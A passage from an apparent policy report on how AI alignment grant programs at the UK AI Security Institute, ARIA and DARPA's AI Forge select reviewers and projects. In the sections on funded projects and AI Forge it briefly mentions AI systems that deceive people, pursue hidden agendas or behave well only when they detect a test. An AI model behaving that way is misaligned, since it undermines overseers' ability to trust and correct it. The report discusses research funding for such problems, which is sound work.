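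An earlier version of *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* found that it made no measurable difference whether the other experts were said to come from the reviewer's own field. This is a bad sign for an alignment specialist on a mixed panel, who may not get extra credit for knowing the subject. But Franzoni and colleagues found that specialists' scores did carry more weight in real funding decisions. Reviewers probably have more influence when they can argue in a meeting than when others see only their scores.

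### An example with four reviewers

Suppose four reviewers score the goals project from 1 to 10, and the funder supports every proposal that averages at least 7. Three of them don't specialize in alignment. They think the problem is important but the plan is vague, and give it 7, 7 and 6. The result then depends on the fourth reviewer:

| Fourth reviewer | Score | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
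| Specialist who sees that the team's approach is new and promising | 9 | 7.25 | Funded |
| Specialist who knows that a similar approach has already failed | 4 | 6.00 | Rejected |
| Another nonspecialist | 7 | 6.75 | Rejected |

The specialist can save the project with a score of 8 or more. If the other three had given it 6, 6 and 5, even a 10 from the specialist would have left the average at 6.75, too low to save it. If they had all given it 9, a 1 from the specialist wouldn't have stopped it.

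Now suppose the program officer replaces the reviewer who gave a 6 with a second specialist who agrees with the first. The project averages 8 if both specialists like it and 5.5 if both think the approach has failed before. The specialists' opinion now changes the average by 2.5 points, up from 1.25 with one specialist, and the result depends less on reviewers who don't know the literature.

If reviewers could see each other's scores, the specialist would have more influence, especially when giving a low score. If the three nonspecialists reacted as Lane's reviewers did, a 9 from the specialist would raise the average by a further 0.35 points, while a 4 would lower it by a further 0.55. These estimates are probably too large, because Lane's reviewers saw scores that seemed to come from several people rather than one.

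Because these specialists have strong opinions, Boudreau's study is a more typical case. Its results imply that replacing one very distant reviewer with a very close one would lower the average of four scores by about 0.2 points. Chance has a larger effect, since single scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points even after the researchers adjusted for the proposals and the reviewers' leniency. For an average of four scores, that means a standard deviation of about 0.85 points.

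If a proposal has a 50 percent chance of reaching the cutoff with four distant reviewers, replacing one of them with a close specialist would lower that chance to about 40 percent, and replacing all four would lower it to about 16 percent. These estimates assume that the proposal's average score follows a bell curve.

That calculation keeps the cutoff fixed, but a funder with a fixed budget would lower it if specialists marked every proposal down. Specialists' harshness therefore matters only when some proposals get specialists and others don't. Suppose a funder sends robotics proposals to roboticists and alignment proposals to whichever computer scientists are free. If Boudreau's pattern holds, the alignment proposals would have an unfair advantage, which is the opposite of the complaint.

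### From medicine to alignment research

The findings on disagreement probably carry over best. Agreement between reviewers is low at several funders and in many subjects, including technology. The stronger reaction to criticism is also plausible in any field, since Lane and colleagues based their experiment on psychological research showing that people generally give more weight to bad news.

It is less clear that alignment specialists would be harsher than other reviewers. Boudreau's explanation depends on merits being easier to see than flaws, which makes sense for a proposal to treat a disease. But the merits of a new definition of "goal" may be as hard to see as its flaws, so a nonspecialist could easily miss both. Most AI researchers in Grace's survey called the alignment problem important, but a reviewer can believe that and still not see how a new definition would help.

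Boudreau's distant reviewers all worked at the same medical school, so they weren't very distant, either. Boudreau and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to larger gaps between fields. An alignment researcher and a database expert may have less in common than a cancer researcher and a diabetes researcher, who share much of their training and agree on what a good experiment looks like. Scores therefore may not keep rising in a straight line as reviewers get further from a proposal's field.

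Favoritism could be stronger in alignment research than at NIH. The field is small and has no agreed paradigm, so specialists may favor their own approach as well as their friends. A researcher who looks for goals inside neural networks might score the goals project very differently from one who thinks only behavior matters. A program officer who can find only two specialists would do well to pick two with different approaches.

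Another problem is telling which reviewers judged well. Li and Franzoni relied heavily on citations and publications to measure this, but a useful negative result from the goals project might attract few citations. Specialists who predict citations well may or may not also predict which alignment projects will make AI safer.

None of these studies reports results for alignment proposals separately, but a funder could run a small experiment by sending each alignment proposal to two specialists and two other AI researchers, chosen at random from lists of qualified people, and comparing the scores they give before any discussion. If the true difference were as large as in Boudreau's experiment, the funder would need about 30 proposals (60 reviews from each group) for an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and somewhat more if some reviewers were much more lenient than others.

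## Two grant programs at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has used both specialist and nonspecialist reviewers. In 2024 it ran a program in which volunteers from many fields reviewed applications. In 2025 it started another in which its own researchers did the first round of screening. The programs funded different kinds of research, so comparing them is not equivalent to running an experiment, but the comparison shows how one funder changed its reviewers along with the research it funded.

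### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, opened the Systemic AI Safety Grants in October 2024. The program funded research on protecting society from the effects of AI, not on making the models safer. For misinformation, the institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024) lists helping people trust legitimate digital content, even while AI output is often unreliable, as in scope and making a model's answers more factual as out of scope.

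This excluded most alignment research. The goals project, which looks for unwanted goals inside a model, would have been out of scope even if the reviewers had liked it. The institute was also more interested in what could happen within two to five years than in highly advanced AI.

Its sample topics covered ten sectors, including schools, courts, emergency services and the water supply. One question was how insurers could price rare but catastrophic AI failures. Another was how operators of critical infrastructure should prepare to suddenly lose an AI system they rely on.

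The first phase had a budget of £4 million, which the government planned to raise to £8.5 million over the whole program, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants* (2024) describes a plan for about 20 one-year grants of up to £200,000 each. Universities, companies and civil society groups could all apply if they were based in the UK, and up to 30 percent of a grant could go to partners abroad. People without an employer could not apply.

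UKRI, the parent body of EPSRC, helped run the competition. On the day applications opened, it opened an online survey for anyone who wanted to review them. UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024) was aimed at industry, researchers, charities and other nonprofits, and UKRI's peer review college, among others. UKRI expected each volunteer to spend about three hours scoring.

According to Ulster University's *EPSRC Grant Reviewer*, one of these reviewers was D. Charles of the university's School of Arts and Humanities, who reviewed nine partial applications for the program. If that took the expected three hours, each application got an average of 20 minutes. This shows that the invitation reached beyond computer science, though a single reviewer can't represent the rest, and a person's department is a poor guide to what they know.

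The volunteers' scores helped decide which applications went to an expert panel. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), an FAQ for applicants, adds that the institute might choose part of the shortlist at random. A funder could do this by accepting the best applications, rejecting the worst and drawing lots among the rest. Since reviewers often disagree about middling applications, a lottery there may lose little accuracy, and it prevents reviewers' shared tastes from deciding the close cases.

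The panel then made recommendations, and the institute took the final decision in line with the program's objectives. It chose 20 projects, according to its *Grants* page, which does not give the number of applications.

Two of the awards went to teams at Oxford, according to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*. Adel Bibi, who works on machine learning, leads a project to test and certify the safety of AI agents that send emails, make bank transactions and book travel. Nick Hawes, a roboticist, and Ruth Chang of the law faculty lead the other, on AI systems that help people make difficult decisions.

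### Why outside volunteers suited the systemic grants

Suppose a team proposes to study how hospitals would cope if an AI system that helps assign beds failed during a flu epidemic. A hospital manager would know whether staff could go back to assigning beds by hand, and a sociologist might ask whether nurses already ignore the system's advice. An alignment researcher would probably know more about the AI system, but most of the project's uncertainty is about the hospital.

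The institute also had no established group of experts to call on. One of its aims was to found a research field, partly by funding groups it knew little about. If it had picked reviewers only from its own contacts, it might have missed the people who could recognize those groups' strengths. An open survey was a sensible way to find such reviewers.

But a program that covers ten sectors needs to match reviewers to applications well. If every reviewer knew one sector well and UKRI assigned three of them to each application at random, the chance that at least one knew the right sector would be only 27 percent. UKRI could do much better by matching reviewers to topics, but it had only 33 hours between the application deadline, just before midnight on November 26, and the start of scoring at nine in the morning on November 28.

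Some projects also needed technical reviewers. A sociologist could explain why people trust an AI agent with their bank account, but would have trouble judging whether Bibi's team could certify that the agent was safe. The expert panel could correct a poor score only if the application passed the volunteers' sift.

The complaint about unsuitable reviewers is mostly misplaced for this program. Few of the volunteers may have known much about alignment, but the program wasn't seeking many proposals on it. That scope also explains why no projects like the goals project were among the winners.

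### The Alignment Project, step by step

The institute changed its method in March 2025, when it opened the Challenge Fund and paired each shortlisted team with a Research Sponsor from the institute. The fund offered up to £200,000 for research on problems such as AI misuse. In July the institute opened the Alignment Project, which used sponsors on a larger scale. This program started with £15 million, offered between £50,000 and £1 million per project, and accepted applicants from any country.

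Its selection process had four steps, which the institute describes in two documents for applicants, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025):

1. **Short application.** The team described its problem and approach in up to 500 words, its planned results and timetable in another 500, and its budget in 200. It also listed up to five earlier pieces of relevant work.
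2. **First cut.** Staff checked whether the team was eligible. Research Sponsors then judged the application.
3. **Revision.** The institute assigned each shortlisted team a sponsor, who spent three or four weeks helping it to improve the research plan and budget.
4. **Final decision.** A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full application, and a selection board decided whether to fund it.

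The institute kept sponsors off the panel to avoid "advocacy bias". A sponsor who has spent a month improving a proposal will want it to win and may struggle to see its remaining flaws.

The AI Security Institute published the results in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Because the institute gives only this minimum, the percentages of all applications below are slightly too high.

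| Stage | Proposals | Share of the previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short applications | 800+ | | 100% |
| Shortlisted | 101 | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Funded | 60 | 59.4% | 7.5% |

The first cut eliminated about 94 percent of the applications that were rejected. The guidance doesn't list the Research Sponsors' names, but many of them were probably alignment specialists, since the institute's alignment team ran the program. At the European Research Council, by contrast, generalists make the first cut and outside specialists join later. Rejections by the Alignment Project are therefore harder to blame on reviewers who didn't know the field.

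Speed is a bigger worry. The institute planned to finish the first cut in a week. If sponsors spent 20 minutes on each 1,200-word application, reading all 800 would take 267 hours, or nearly 18 hours each for a team of 15. That is manageable, but it leaves little time to look up an unfamiliar method or ask a colleague for a second opinion.

The shortlisted teams then had a better than even chance of winning. The sponsors may have chosen well, or their help may have made the proposals stronger. The figures don't show how much each mattered, because every shortlisted team was offered the same kind of help.

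The institute gave no individual feedback to the about 700 teams rejected at the first stage, so they could not tell whether they had narrowly missed the shortlist or misunderstood the program. NSF, by contrast, sends applicants their reviews. The lack of feedback also makes the complaint harder to test, because these applicants have no comments to show anyone.

### The advisers

The AI Security Institute names seven expert advisers for the Alignment Project.

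| Adviser | Post | Main field |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | University of Montreal and Mila, an AI research institute | Machine learning |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon University | Machine learning |
| Shafi Goldwasser | UC Berkeley and the Simons Institute | Cryptography and the theory of computing |
| Andrea Lincoln | Boston University | Theoretical computer science |
| Marcelo Mattar | New York University | Psychology and neuroscience |
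| Sydney Levine | Google DeepMind | Cognitive science |
| Buck Shlegeris | Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group | Controlling AI systems that may be misaligned |

Of the advisers, only Shlegeris is known mainly for AI safety research, although Bengio has moved into it in recent years. According to Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of the program, the advisers guide the program's strategy and vision. Neither the funder nor the institute describes them as scoring applications, so their fields are poor evidence of whether AI safety specialists reviewed the proposals.

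### The usual criteria, with specialist judges

The institute changed who reviewed proposals but kept many of the usual criteria. A proposal had to be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and its team had to be likely to deliver.

To count as feasible, a proposal needed clear objectives, a method, expected outcomes and a realistic timetable. The goals project would struggle to meet these requirements. A sponsor could suggest that the team test its definitions on planted goals, but only after the proposal had passed the feasibility test once.

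Under the innovation criterion, by contrast, the institute wanted projects to go beyond small improvements on existing work. A routine project to write more questions for an existing safety test might therefore be feasible and still fail. Whether a pass-all rule favors the least risky proposal depends on the funder's criteria.

The guidance also asked teams to show the "expertise, experience, and track record" to carry out the project. When asked about career changers with little research experience, the AI Security Institute said it would consider each case, but that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. It also refused to pay for training because it expected teams to already have the skills they needed.

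Yet the institute said it welcomed people who were just beginning to explore alignment. The two statements are compatible if a strong record in another subject counts. A distinguished economist who is new to alignment has decades of finished research to cite, while a recent graduate who has spent two years reading alignment forums may have little.

The small nonprofit behind the goals project falls in between. It could list its two preprints, since the institute named preprints as acceptable outputs alongside publications, patents and products. The sponsors might also have known its forum posts. The institute published its own research agenda on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, so its staff were probably better able to judge such writing than most reviewers at public funders.

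It is unclear how strictly the sponsors applied the pass-all rule. In another answer, the institute said it would assess short applications "holistically", which suggests an overall judgment. A sponsor who liked the goals project might have passed it on feasibility despite doubts and relied on the revision stage to fix the plan.

### Nonprofits, companies and people working alone

The Alignment Project was much more open to applicants outside universities than NSF's safe learning program was, but the terms depended on the applicant:

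- **Nonprofits** could apply from any country if they were legally registered there. They normally received grants.
- **Companies** could apply, but only some of the funders would support them. They might have to give an investor a share of the company in return for the money.
- **Independent researchers** could apply, including in teams of one or two. The institute would usually pair them with an organization that could receive and manage the grant.
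- **Doctoral students** could work on a project but could not lead it unless their university employed them. If a student led a shortlisted application, the institute would ask the team to name an employed member as leader instead.

Organizations that sold goods or services faced another limit. Those classed as enterprises under UK law could be ineligible if they had received more than £315,000 in certain UK grants over three fiscal years. This generally didn't affect universities or charities, but it might affect a research group that also sold AI software.

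The institute paid its grants monthly in arrears, after receiving reports on agreed milestones. Suppose a nonprofit wins £480,000 for a two-year project and spends £20,000 a month. If the first payment arrives a month after the first report, the nonprofit must find £40,000 before it receives any of the grant. A large university would easily cover that, but a group of three might have to delay salaries.

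The institute could make one payment in advance in exceptional cases. It also checked applicants' finances before making an award and would reject those it considered unstable. This protects public money, but a small team could be rejected because of its finances even if alignment specialists gave its proposal excellent scores.

### Who won

The 60 funded projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute says the projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields.

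The table sorts six of the winning projects by type of host organization and main research area. It includes the three projects the institute described in its announcement, two from Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, and one announced by the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany. The research areas reflect what the teams plan to do, not their members' job titles.

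| Project | Host | Type of host | Research area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero | Nonacademic safety organization | Design of safer AI systems |
| Rules and incentives for AI systems | Yale, MIT | Universities | Economics |
| More predictable training methods | Stanford | University | Mathematics of training |
| How training can produce dangerous misalignment | Stanford | University | Mathematics of training |
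| Data that reflect people's honest preferences | Stanford | University | Statistics and learning from preferences |
| Whether models can tell that they are being tested | ELLIS Institute | Research institute | Behavior of AI models |

Four of the six projects are at universities, one is at a research institute and one is at a nonacademic safety organization. These shares can't be generalized to all 60 awards, because the institute picked its three examples to illustrate the program's range and Stanford publicized its own winners. But the six projects can still disprove a claim that something never happens.

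LawZero is a counterexample to the claim that public funders reject every nonacademic safety organization. Its Scientist AI project is an attempt to build an AI system that is safe by design. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking part to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive people or pursue a hidden agenda.

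But Bengio, one of the most famous computer scientists in the world, founded LawZero, so the award is weak evidence that the small nonprofit behind the goals project would have a fair chance.

Bengio was also one of the program's seven advisers. The institute said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first cut onward, but it didn't say in its announcement how it handled this one. Bengio may have had no part in the decision. The field has so few senior people that a funder would lose good advisers or good applicants if it barred its advisers' organizations from applying. But funders should at least tell the public which advisers stepped aside.

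A panel that funded only its friends in the alignment community would probably not have chosen the economists' project. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules, incentives and information affect people's behavior, and want to apply these ideas to AI systems. For instance, developers can design an AI system to forget what it has learned, which an employer can't do with a human worker.

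It also requires expertise in economics, because an alignment researcher who sees why forgetting matters for safety may still miss an error in the economic model. In its announcement, the institute credits "expert reviewers" for the final assessments but doesn't give their fields. If none of them was an economist, this program had an expertise mismatch too, though the reverse of the usual complaint that reviewers lack expertise in AI safety.

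### One team's influence on the first cut

Replacing outside reviewers with an in-house team gives that team a lot of power. The independent panel could choose only among the 101 proposals that the sponsors had shortlisted, so it couldn't reconsider any they had turned down.

Suppose 80 of the 800 applications rely on an approach that most of the sponsors consider hopeless. If these applications did as well as the rest, about ten would reach the shortlist and six would win awards. If the sponsors shortlist only two, about one will win. That is the right result if the sponsors are correct, but if they are wrong, the panel will see too few of these proposals to notice the mistake.

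Volunteers also make mistakes, but their mistakes tend to differ from one another, so when scores are averaged, one reviewer's excessive harshness may offset another's generosity. Colleagues who share an office and a research agenda are more likely to make the same mistake, which averaging won't remove.

The team had strong views on research priorities. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, it wrote that it had deliberately focused its agenda on areas that the AI safety community underrates. The institute's *Our priority research areas* acknowledges that it covers some topics in more detail, largely because the team or its collaborators had worked on them. Applicants working on those topics had a better guide to what the sponsors wanted to read.

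Such a focus can make sense, because a public program can add more by supporting neglected areas if other funders already support the popular ones. But a large program can also shift the whole field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder in the area, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The sponsors' choices affected more money than that, since the Alignment Project's first £15 million was worth about $20 million.

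The team also likes theoretical work, which complicates the usual complaint that sets alignment researchers against people who want mathematical guarantees. Two of the program's advisers, Goldwasser and Lincoln, praised it specifically for seeking provable guarantees of alignment, and at least three of the six projects in the table are largely theoretical. An alignment specialist may be just as demanding about proofs as a formal methods expert, but will want proofs of different things.

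Experimental projects still had a chance. The institute told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiment, and it accepted topics outside its list. The ELLIS Institute's study of whether models notice tests is about the behavior of AI systems rather than mathematical guarantees. Finding out whether theory had an advantage would require a list of all 800 applications, sorted by approach, rather than only the list of winners.

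With little extra work, the institute could check its first cut by having the independent panel read a random sample of rejected short applications. If the panel wanted to shortlist two out of 50, the first cut was probably working well, but if it wanted 15, the institute should look for a pattern in what its reviewers missed. The institute could also let people outside the team nominate a few rejected proposals for a second reading.

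### AI companies among the funders

Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed the Alignment Project from the start. OpenAI and Microsoft had joined by February 2026, when total funding reached £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Other backers include philanthropies, investors, government bodies in Canada and Australia, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has its own process for choosing projects.

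The guidance allowed each of these funders to score applications by its own criteria, whereas NSF's philanthropic partners could only observe. In the British program, a company whose models alignment researchers study could have some say over which projects it funds.

Two proposals might reach the final stage with equal scores, one to make a company's models easier to train and the other to look for dangerous behavior that the company's own tests miss. The company might prefer to fund the first. It could leave the second to other funders without rejecting it, and if the remaining money ran out, the second project would go unfunded.

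The institute's announcement doesn't show that this happened, because it doesn't match funders with projects or give separate criteria for each funder. The institute announced OpenAI's contribution and the first awards together, so OpenAI may have joined too late to influence the scores. But the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later valued the first round's awards at more than £27 million, so OpenAI's money probably paid for some of them.

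At least one adviser, Levine of Google DeepMind, works for an AI company too. A conflict of interest is possible whenever a project could help or embarrass that company, although the risk is smaller if the advisers only set broad priorities.

Government funding gives research some protection from AI companies' influence. The ELLIS Institute received its grant from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which funds the AI Security Institute. Its project studies whether models behave well only because they detect a test. Such a finding could embarrass the company that built the model, so the research shouldn't depend on a company's approval.

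The institute also has good reasons to accept the companies' help. They can provide money and computing power, and their researchers know things about large models that few academics do. Mia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said the field needs independent teams that test different assumptions. The institute could keep these benefits and reduce the risk by pooling the companies' money and letting the selection board allocate it. Failing that, it could publish each funder's criteria and the projects that funder paid for.

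For-profit applicants depend the most on individual funders, because only some funders will consider them. Equity investors usually hope for a return. The institute's alignment specialists might equally admire one company's plan to sell a tool for monitoring AI agents and another's plan to publish a new definition of goals, but the second plan probably can't earn investors a return, while the first may.

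### The 2026 round

When the institute announced the 60 awards in February 2026, it said that a second round would open that summer. The round did not open, and by August the project's website listed applications as closed and said that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

Some of the people who ran the first round are also leaving. The founding team of Sequent, a new nonprofit for alignment research, includes Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the institute's alignment team. More researchers from that team plan to join them. Neither Sequent nor the institute has said that the departures caused the change of plan, which could also be due to money or a change in priorities.

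Sequent's founders want stronger reasons to trust advanced AI than experiments on current models can provide, and they plan to invest heavily in theory. This makes it more plausible that a preference for theory influenced the first round, though people who prefer theory can still judge other research fairly.

The departures show that an in-house program that relies on a few specialists to read every application may struggle without them, whereas EPSRC could lose a dozen reviewers and still have thousands. Replacements could be hard to find. Sequent acknowledges that experienced alignment researchers are already scarce and that its plan to employ 40 to 80 people within two years may worsen the shortage.

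## ARIA's Safeguarded AI and the US AI Forge program

At the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one programme director designs a research program, reads the proposals and recommends which to fund, while other experts only advise. In the United States, university teams in a new program called AI Forge pitch their projects to a council led by two government agencies, with AI companies as advisers. Neither program uses an ordinary peer panel, so a complaint about reviewers' expertise would have to be about ARIA's programme director or AI Forge's council and advisers.

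### How an ARIA director chooses projects

ARIA asks applicants to start with a concept paper of up to three pages (ARIA, 2024). Staff check the applicants' identity, look for possible national security risks and conflicts of interest, and check whether the idea is in scope. The programme director and at least one outside reviewer then judge the idea's merits. ARIA encourages or discourages a full proposal, but apparently lets the applicant decide whether to submit one.

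The director and at least three other experts, two of them from outside the agency, read each full proposal. They score it on every criterion and as a whole, then meet to discuss it. The director can question the applicants after the meeting, so a proposal doesn't have to be rejected over a misunderstanding.

No reviewer can pass or fail an applicant. The overall score reflects a reviewer's general view of the proposal, not a sum or an average, and reviewers don't rank proposals against one another. The director uses the reviewers' opinions to assemble a portfolio, defends it at a formal selection meeting and sends it to ARIA's chief executive for approval.

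ARIA expects proposals to "spike", meaning they should be outstanding in some respects and may be weak in others. The goals project, which scored 9 for importance and 4 for feasibility, fails a rule that requires a pass on every criterion, but an ARIA director could argue that its importance justifies the risk. The director could also reject the steering project, which averaged 8, because it added nothing to the portfolio.

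How much this helps with an expertise mismatch depends on the director. If a reviewer asks the goals project for an error bound, a director who knows alignment research will recognize that the reviewer has misunderstood the project and can discount the score. A director who doesn't know the field may take the comment seriously, and no panel can outvote the director. The risk is greatest at the concept stage, where the director and one outside reviewer may be the only people who judge a paper's merits.

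ARIA's conflict rules create another difficulty because the field is small. A programme director with a real or perceived conflict of interest involving an applicant must withdraw from the decision and can't see the proposal, so another programme director takes over. A well-connected alignment specialist might therefore have to hand some of the programme's best proposals to a colleague who works on something else.

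Directors have to justify their choices only within the agency, so a rejected applicant who suspects the director simply disliked the approach would have trouble checking.

### The thesis behind Safeguarded AI

Before an ARIA program opens, its director publishes a thesis explaining the hypothesis behind it. David Dalrymple, the first director of Safeguarded AI, gave the original thesis the subtitle "Constructing safety by design" (Dalrymple, in *Safeguarded AI*). The idea is to have mathematical evidence, before anyone relies on an AI system, that it will behave safely.

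ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the main ingredients. Suppose an AI system designs software to run the pumps in a city's water supply. Engineers would need four things:

- a world model, which describes how the water level in each tank responds to pumping and demand
- a specification, such as a requirement that no tank ever falls below its emergency reserve
- a controller, which could be a neural network that decides when to run each pump
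- a proof certificate, an argument that the controller meets the specification if the world model is right

A computer can check the certificate quickly, even if finding it was very hard. The engineers then don't have to trust the AI that designed the controller, because a valid certificate holds whatever goal the AI had.

Like any safety proof, the certificate depends on its assumptions, so it doesn't cover burst pipes if the world model leaves them out. The specification can also be incomplete. If it requires only that the tanks stay full, a controller could satisfy it by cutting off water to a hospital. Dalrymple's program therefore funded languages for writing world models that represent several kinds of uncertainty.

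The goals project would probably have failed ARIA's scope check, because the nonprofit wants to identify a language model's goals, while Safeguarded AI aims to make knowing them less important. An alignment specialist could admire both ideas and still reject the project as off topic.

This complicates the complaint that formal methods experts are poor judges of alignment research, because in this program the director made formal methods the center of the plan. A funder without a review panel can still favor proofs, just as the alignment specialists who ran the Alignment Project liked theory.

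### Who received the money

ARIA is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI. Its theory projects include at least 12 with leaders at universities, among them Oxford, Edinburgh, York, Bristol and Pisa. At least five others list no university:

| Project leader | Organization | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Vanessa Kosoy | Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) | Learning-theoretic AI safety |
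| David Jaz Myers | Topos Research UK | Mathematics of systems built from parts |
| Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs | Glasgow Lab for AI Verification | Programming methods for such systems |
| David Corfield | Independent researcher | Philosophy and applied category theory |
| Matteo Capucci | Independent researcher | Theory of specification languages |

ALTER is a nonprofit, and Kosoy is an alignment researcher who is trying to give the field a mathematical foundation. The award is a second counterexample, after LawZero, to the claim that public funders always reject nonacademic safety organizations. It is arguably a better one because ALTER, unlike LawZero, was not founded by a Turing Award winner. The grants to Corfield and Capucci also show that applicants can win funding without a well-known employer, or without any employer.

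The number of nonprofits and independent researchers that ARIA rejected isn't public, so these awards don't show that it is more open than other funders. The awards may also reflect the subject, since a mathematician working alone can make progress on a specification language with a laptop but couldn't train a large model.

The list clearly reflects one person's taste. Of the 17 theory projects counted here, six have "category", "categories" or "categorical" in their titles. Category theory is a very abstract branch of mathematics that studies structures through the relationships between them. It suits a program meant to combine models of many different systems, and ARIA sought experts in it, along with specialists in probability, logic and dynamical systems. But an ordinary panel of computer scientists would probably have asked whether one AI safety program needed so much of it.

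Reviewers for such proposals are also hard to find. Someone who has studied deceptive chatbots for ten years may not be able to follow a proposal on "double categorical systems theory", let alone judge whether it would work. ARIA lets directors add reviewers when a proposal needs particular expertise, and for these projects the right reviewer might be a mathematician who has never thought about AI risk.

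### How the program changed course

ARIA had planned to fund specialized AI systems that could use the program's mathematical tools. In November 2025 it decided to fund the tools themselves instead, making them broader and more powerful so that the next generation of AI could build on them. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives the rapid progress of frontier AI as the reason.

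This example shows how a director with discretion can drop a promised competition for specialized systems if commercial models have made them unnecessary. A conventional funder may feel bound to run it anyway. People who were preparing to compete lose the chance to win that money, but their complaint would have nothing to do with a reviewer's expertise.

Dalrymple has since become the program's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann has taken over as director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann had worked on the program since before it began and had effectively been running it with Dalrymple. The existing contracts for the mathematical tools continued with the same funding and objectives.

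In *Safeguarded AI*, a second version of the thesis, Ammann writes that the original aimed to show that frontier AI could have real economic impact in business- and safety-critical settings. ARIA now says the aim is to make society more resilient by using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems, including physical systems controlled by software. It is accepting applications for cybersecurity work on a rolling basis.

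Choosing an internal successor kept the program stable, which matters to teams halfway through a grant. But applicants whose approach didn't convince Dalrymple probably won't fare much better with Ammann. An outside director might have favored different approaches, but could also have abandoned useful work.

### Whether directors take more risks

The best-known evidence on director-led funding comes from ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research. Its program directors, like ARIA's, can depart from reviewers' scores. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney (2018) used the agency's internal records to study which proposals the directors picked. The directors tended to favor proposals that reviewers disagreed about, especially if at least one reviewer rated the proposal highly.

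Such proposals do badly when a funder averages reviewers' scores, as the goals project did when one of its four reviewers disliked it. A director who chose projects the way ARPA-E's directors do might well pick the goals project anyway.

Evidence on the results is more mixed. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy* (Goldstein et al., 2020) follows 25 startups that won ARPA-E money in 2010. They patented more than rejected applicants and other cleantech startups. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not significantly better than the other cleantech startups.

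The patents can't all be credited to the directors' judgment, because a startup with more money can do more research whoever chose it. A cleaner test would compare projects that directors funded despite low scores with projects that reviewers scored highly. Patents, like citations, are also a poor guide to the value of alignment research.

A director with discretion over funding can pick projects that all depend on the same assumption, which raises the chance that every project fails even if each one's own chance of success stays the same. Suppose a funder backs 20 projects, each with a 15 percent chance of success. If the projects are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 96 percent. Now suppose the director picks 20 projects that all depend on one assumption, which has a 30 percent chance of being true. If it is true, each project has a 50 percent chance of success,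 and if it is false, they all fail. Each project still has a 15 percent chance, and the funder can still expect three successes on average, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 30 percent.

Safeguarded AI is probably somewhere between these extremes. Its projects use different mathematics, but most would lose much of their value to AI safety if nobody could write good enough world models for the systems that matter. This risk is acceptable for ARIA if its other directors fund different approaches. It would be more serious if one director controlled most of a country's public money for alignment, or if several directors came from the same small circle.

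### Who wrote AI Forge's list of challenges

AI Forge spreads the decision across several institutions. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, developed the program with NSF, and both worked closely with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the government's standards institute. America's AI Action Plan, a White House policy document, had called for such a program.

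DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced the program's public launch on June 1, along with 15 research challenges, five each on interpretability, AI control and robustness against adversaries. The *AI Forge* report, which sets out the challenges, traces them to a January 2026 workshop attended by eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, and other government representatives. The organizers also drew on conversations with the Action Plan's authors.

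That account doesn't include university researchers or safety nonprofits, although universities are supposed to do the work. Some of the companies' representatives may have been alignment specialists, since large AI companies employ many of them. Even so, anyone with a different idea of the most important problems had to attend the workshop, or know someone who did, to raise it.

The list is closer to alignment research than NSF's program on safe learning-enabled systems was. It includes goal misgeneralization, the subject of the goals project, as one cause of AI failures. It also covers models that behave differently when they detect a test, and how to check scientific results from AI systems whose knowledge exceeds that of their human judges. Attacks by adversaries, which the earlier NSF program left out, make up a third of the list.

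But the challenges favor work that is nearly ready to use. In one, researchers must turn academic demonstrations of interpretability into dependable tools that let operators predict and audit a model's behavior. Another, which mentions goal misgeneralization, requires robust tests and verifiable evidence. The nonprofit could perhaps offer those in the third year of its project, but hardly in the first.

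The list also includes some assumptions that a reviewer might want to question. One of the robustness challenges is based on the view that the benefits of AI systems that keep learning after deployment outweigh the risks, and it calls for research to make them secure. Some alignment researchers would dispute this view, because a system that keeps changing is harder to test. They would have to accept it to write a suitable proposal, regardless of who reviewed the proposal.

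DARPA planned to update the challenges every six months, which gives it a chance to correct such choices. GovSignals, a company that runs the program's online platform, has already posted a second list. The new list adds a fourth area, on whether people can justify their continued trust in a system as conditions change, and cuts the robustness challenges from five to two.

### One answer from each university

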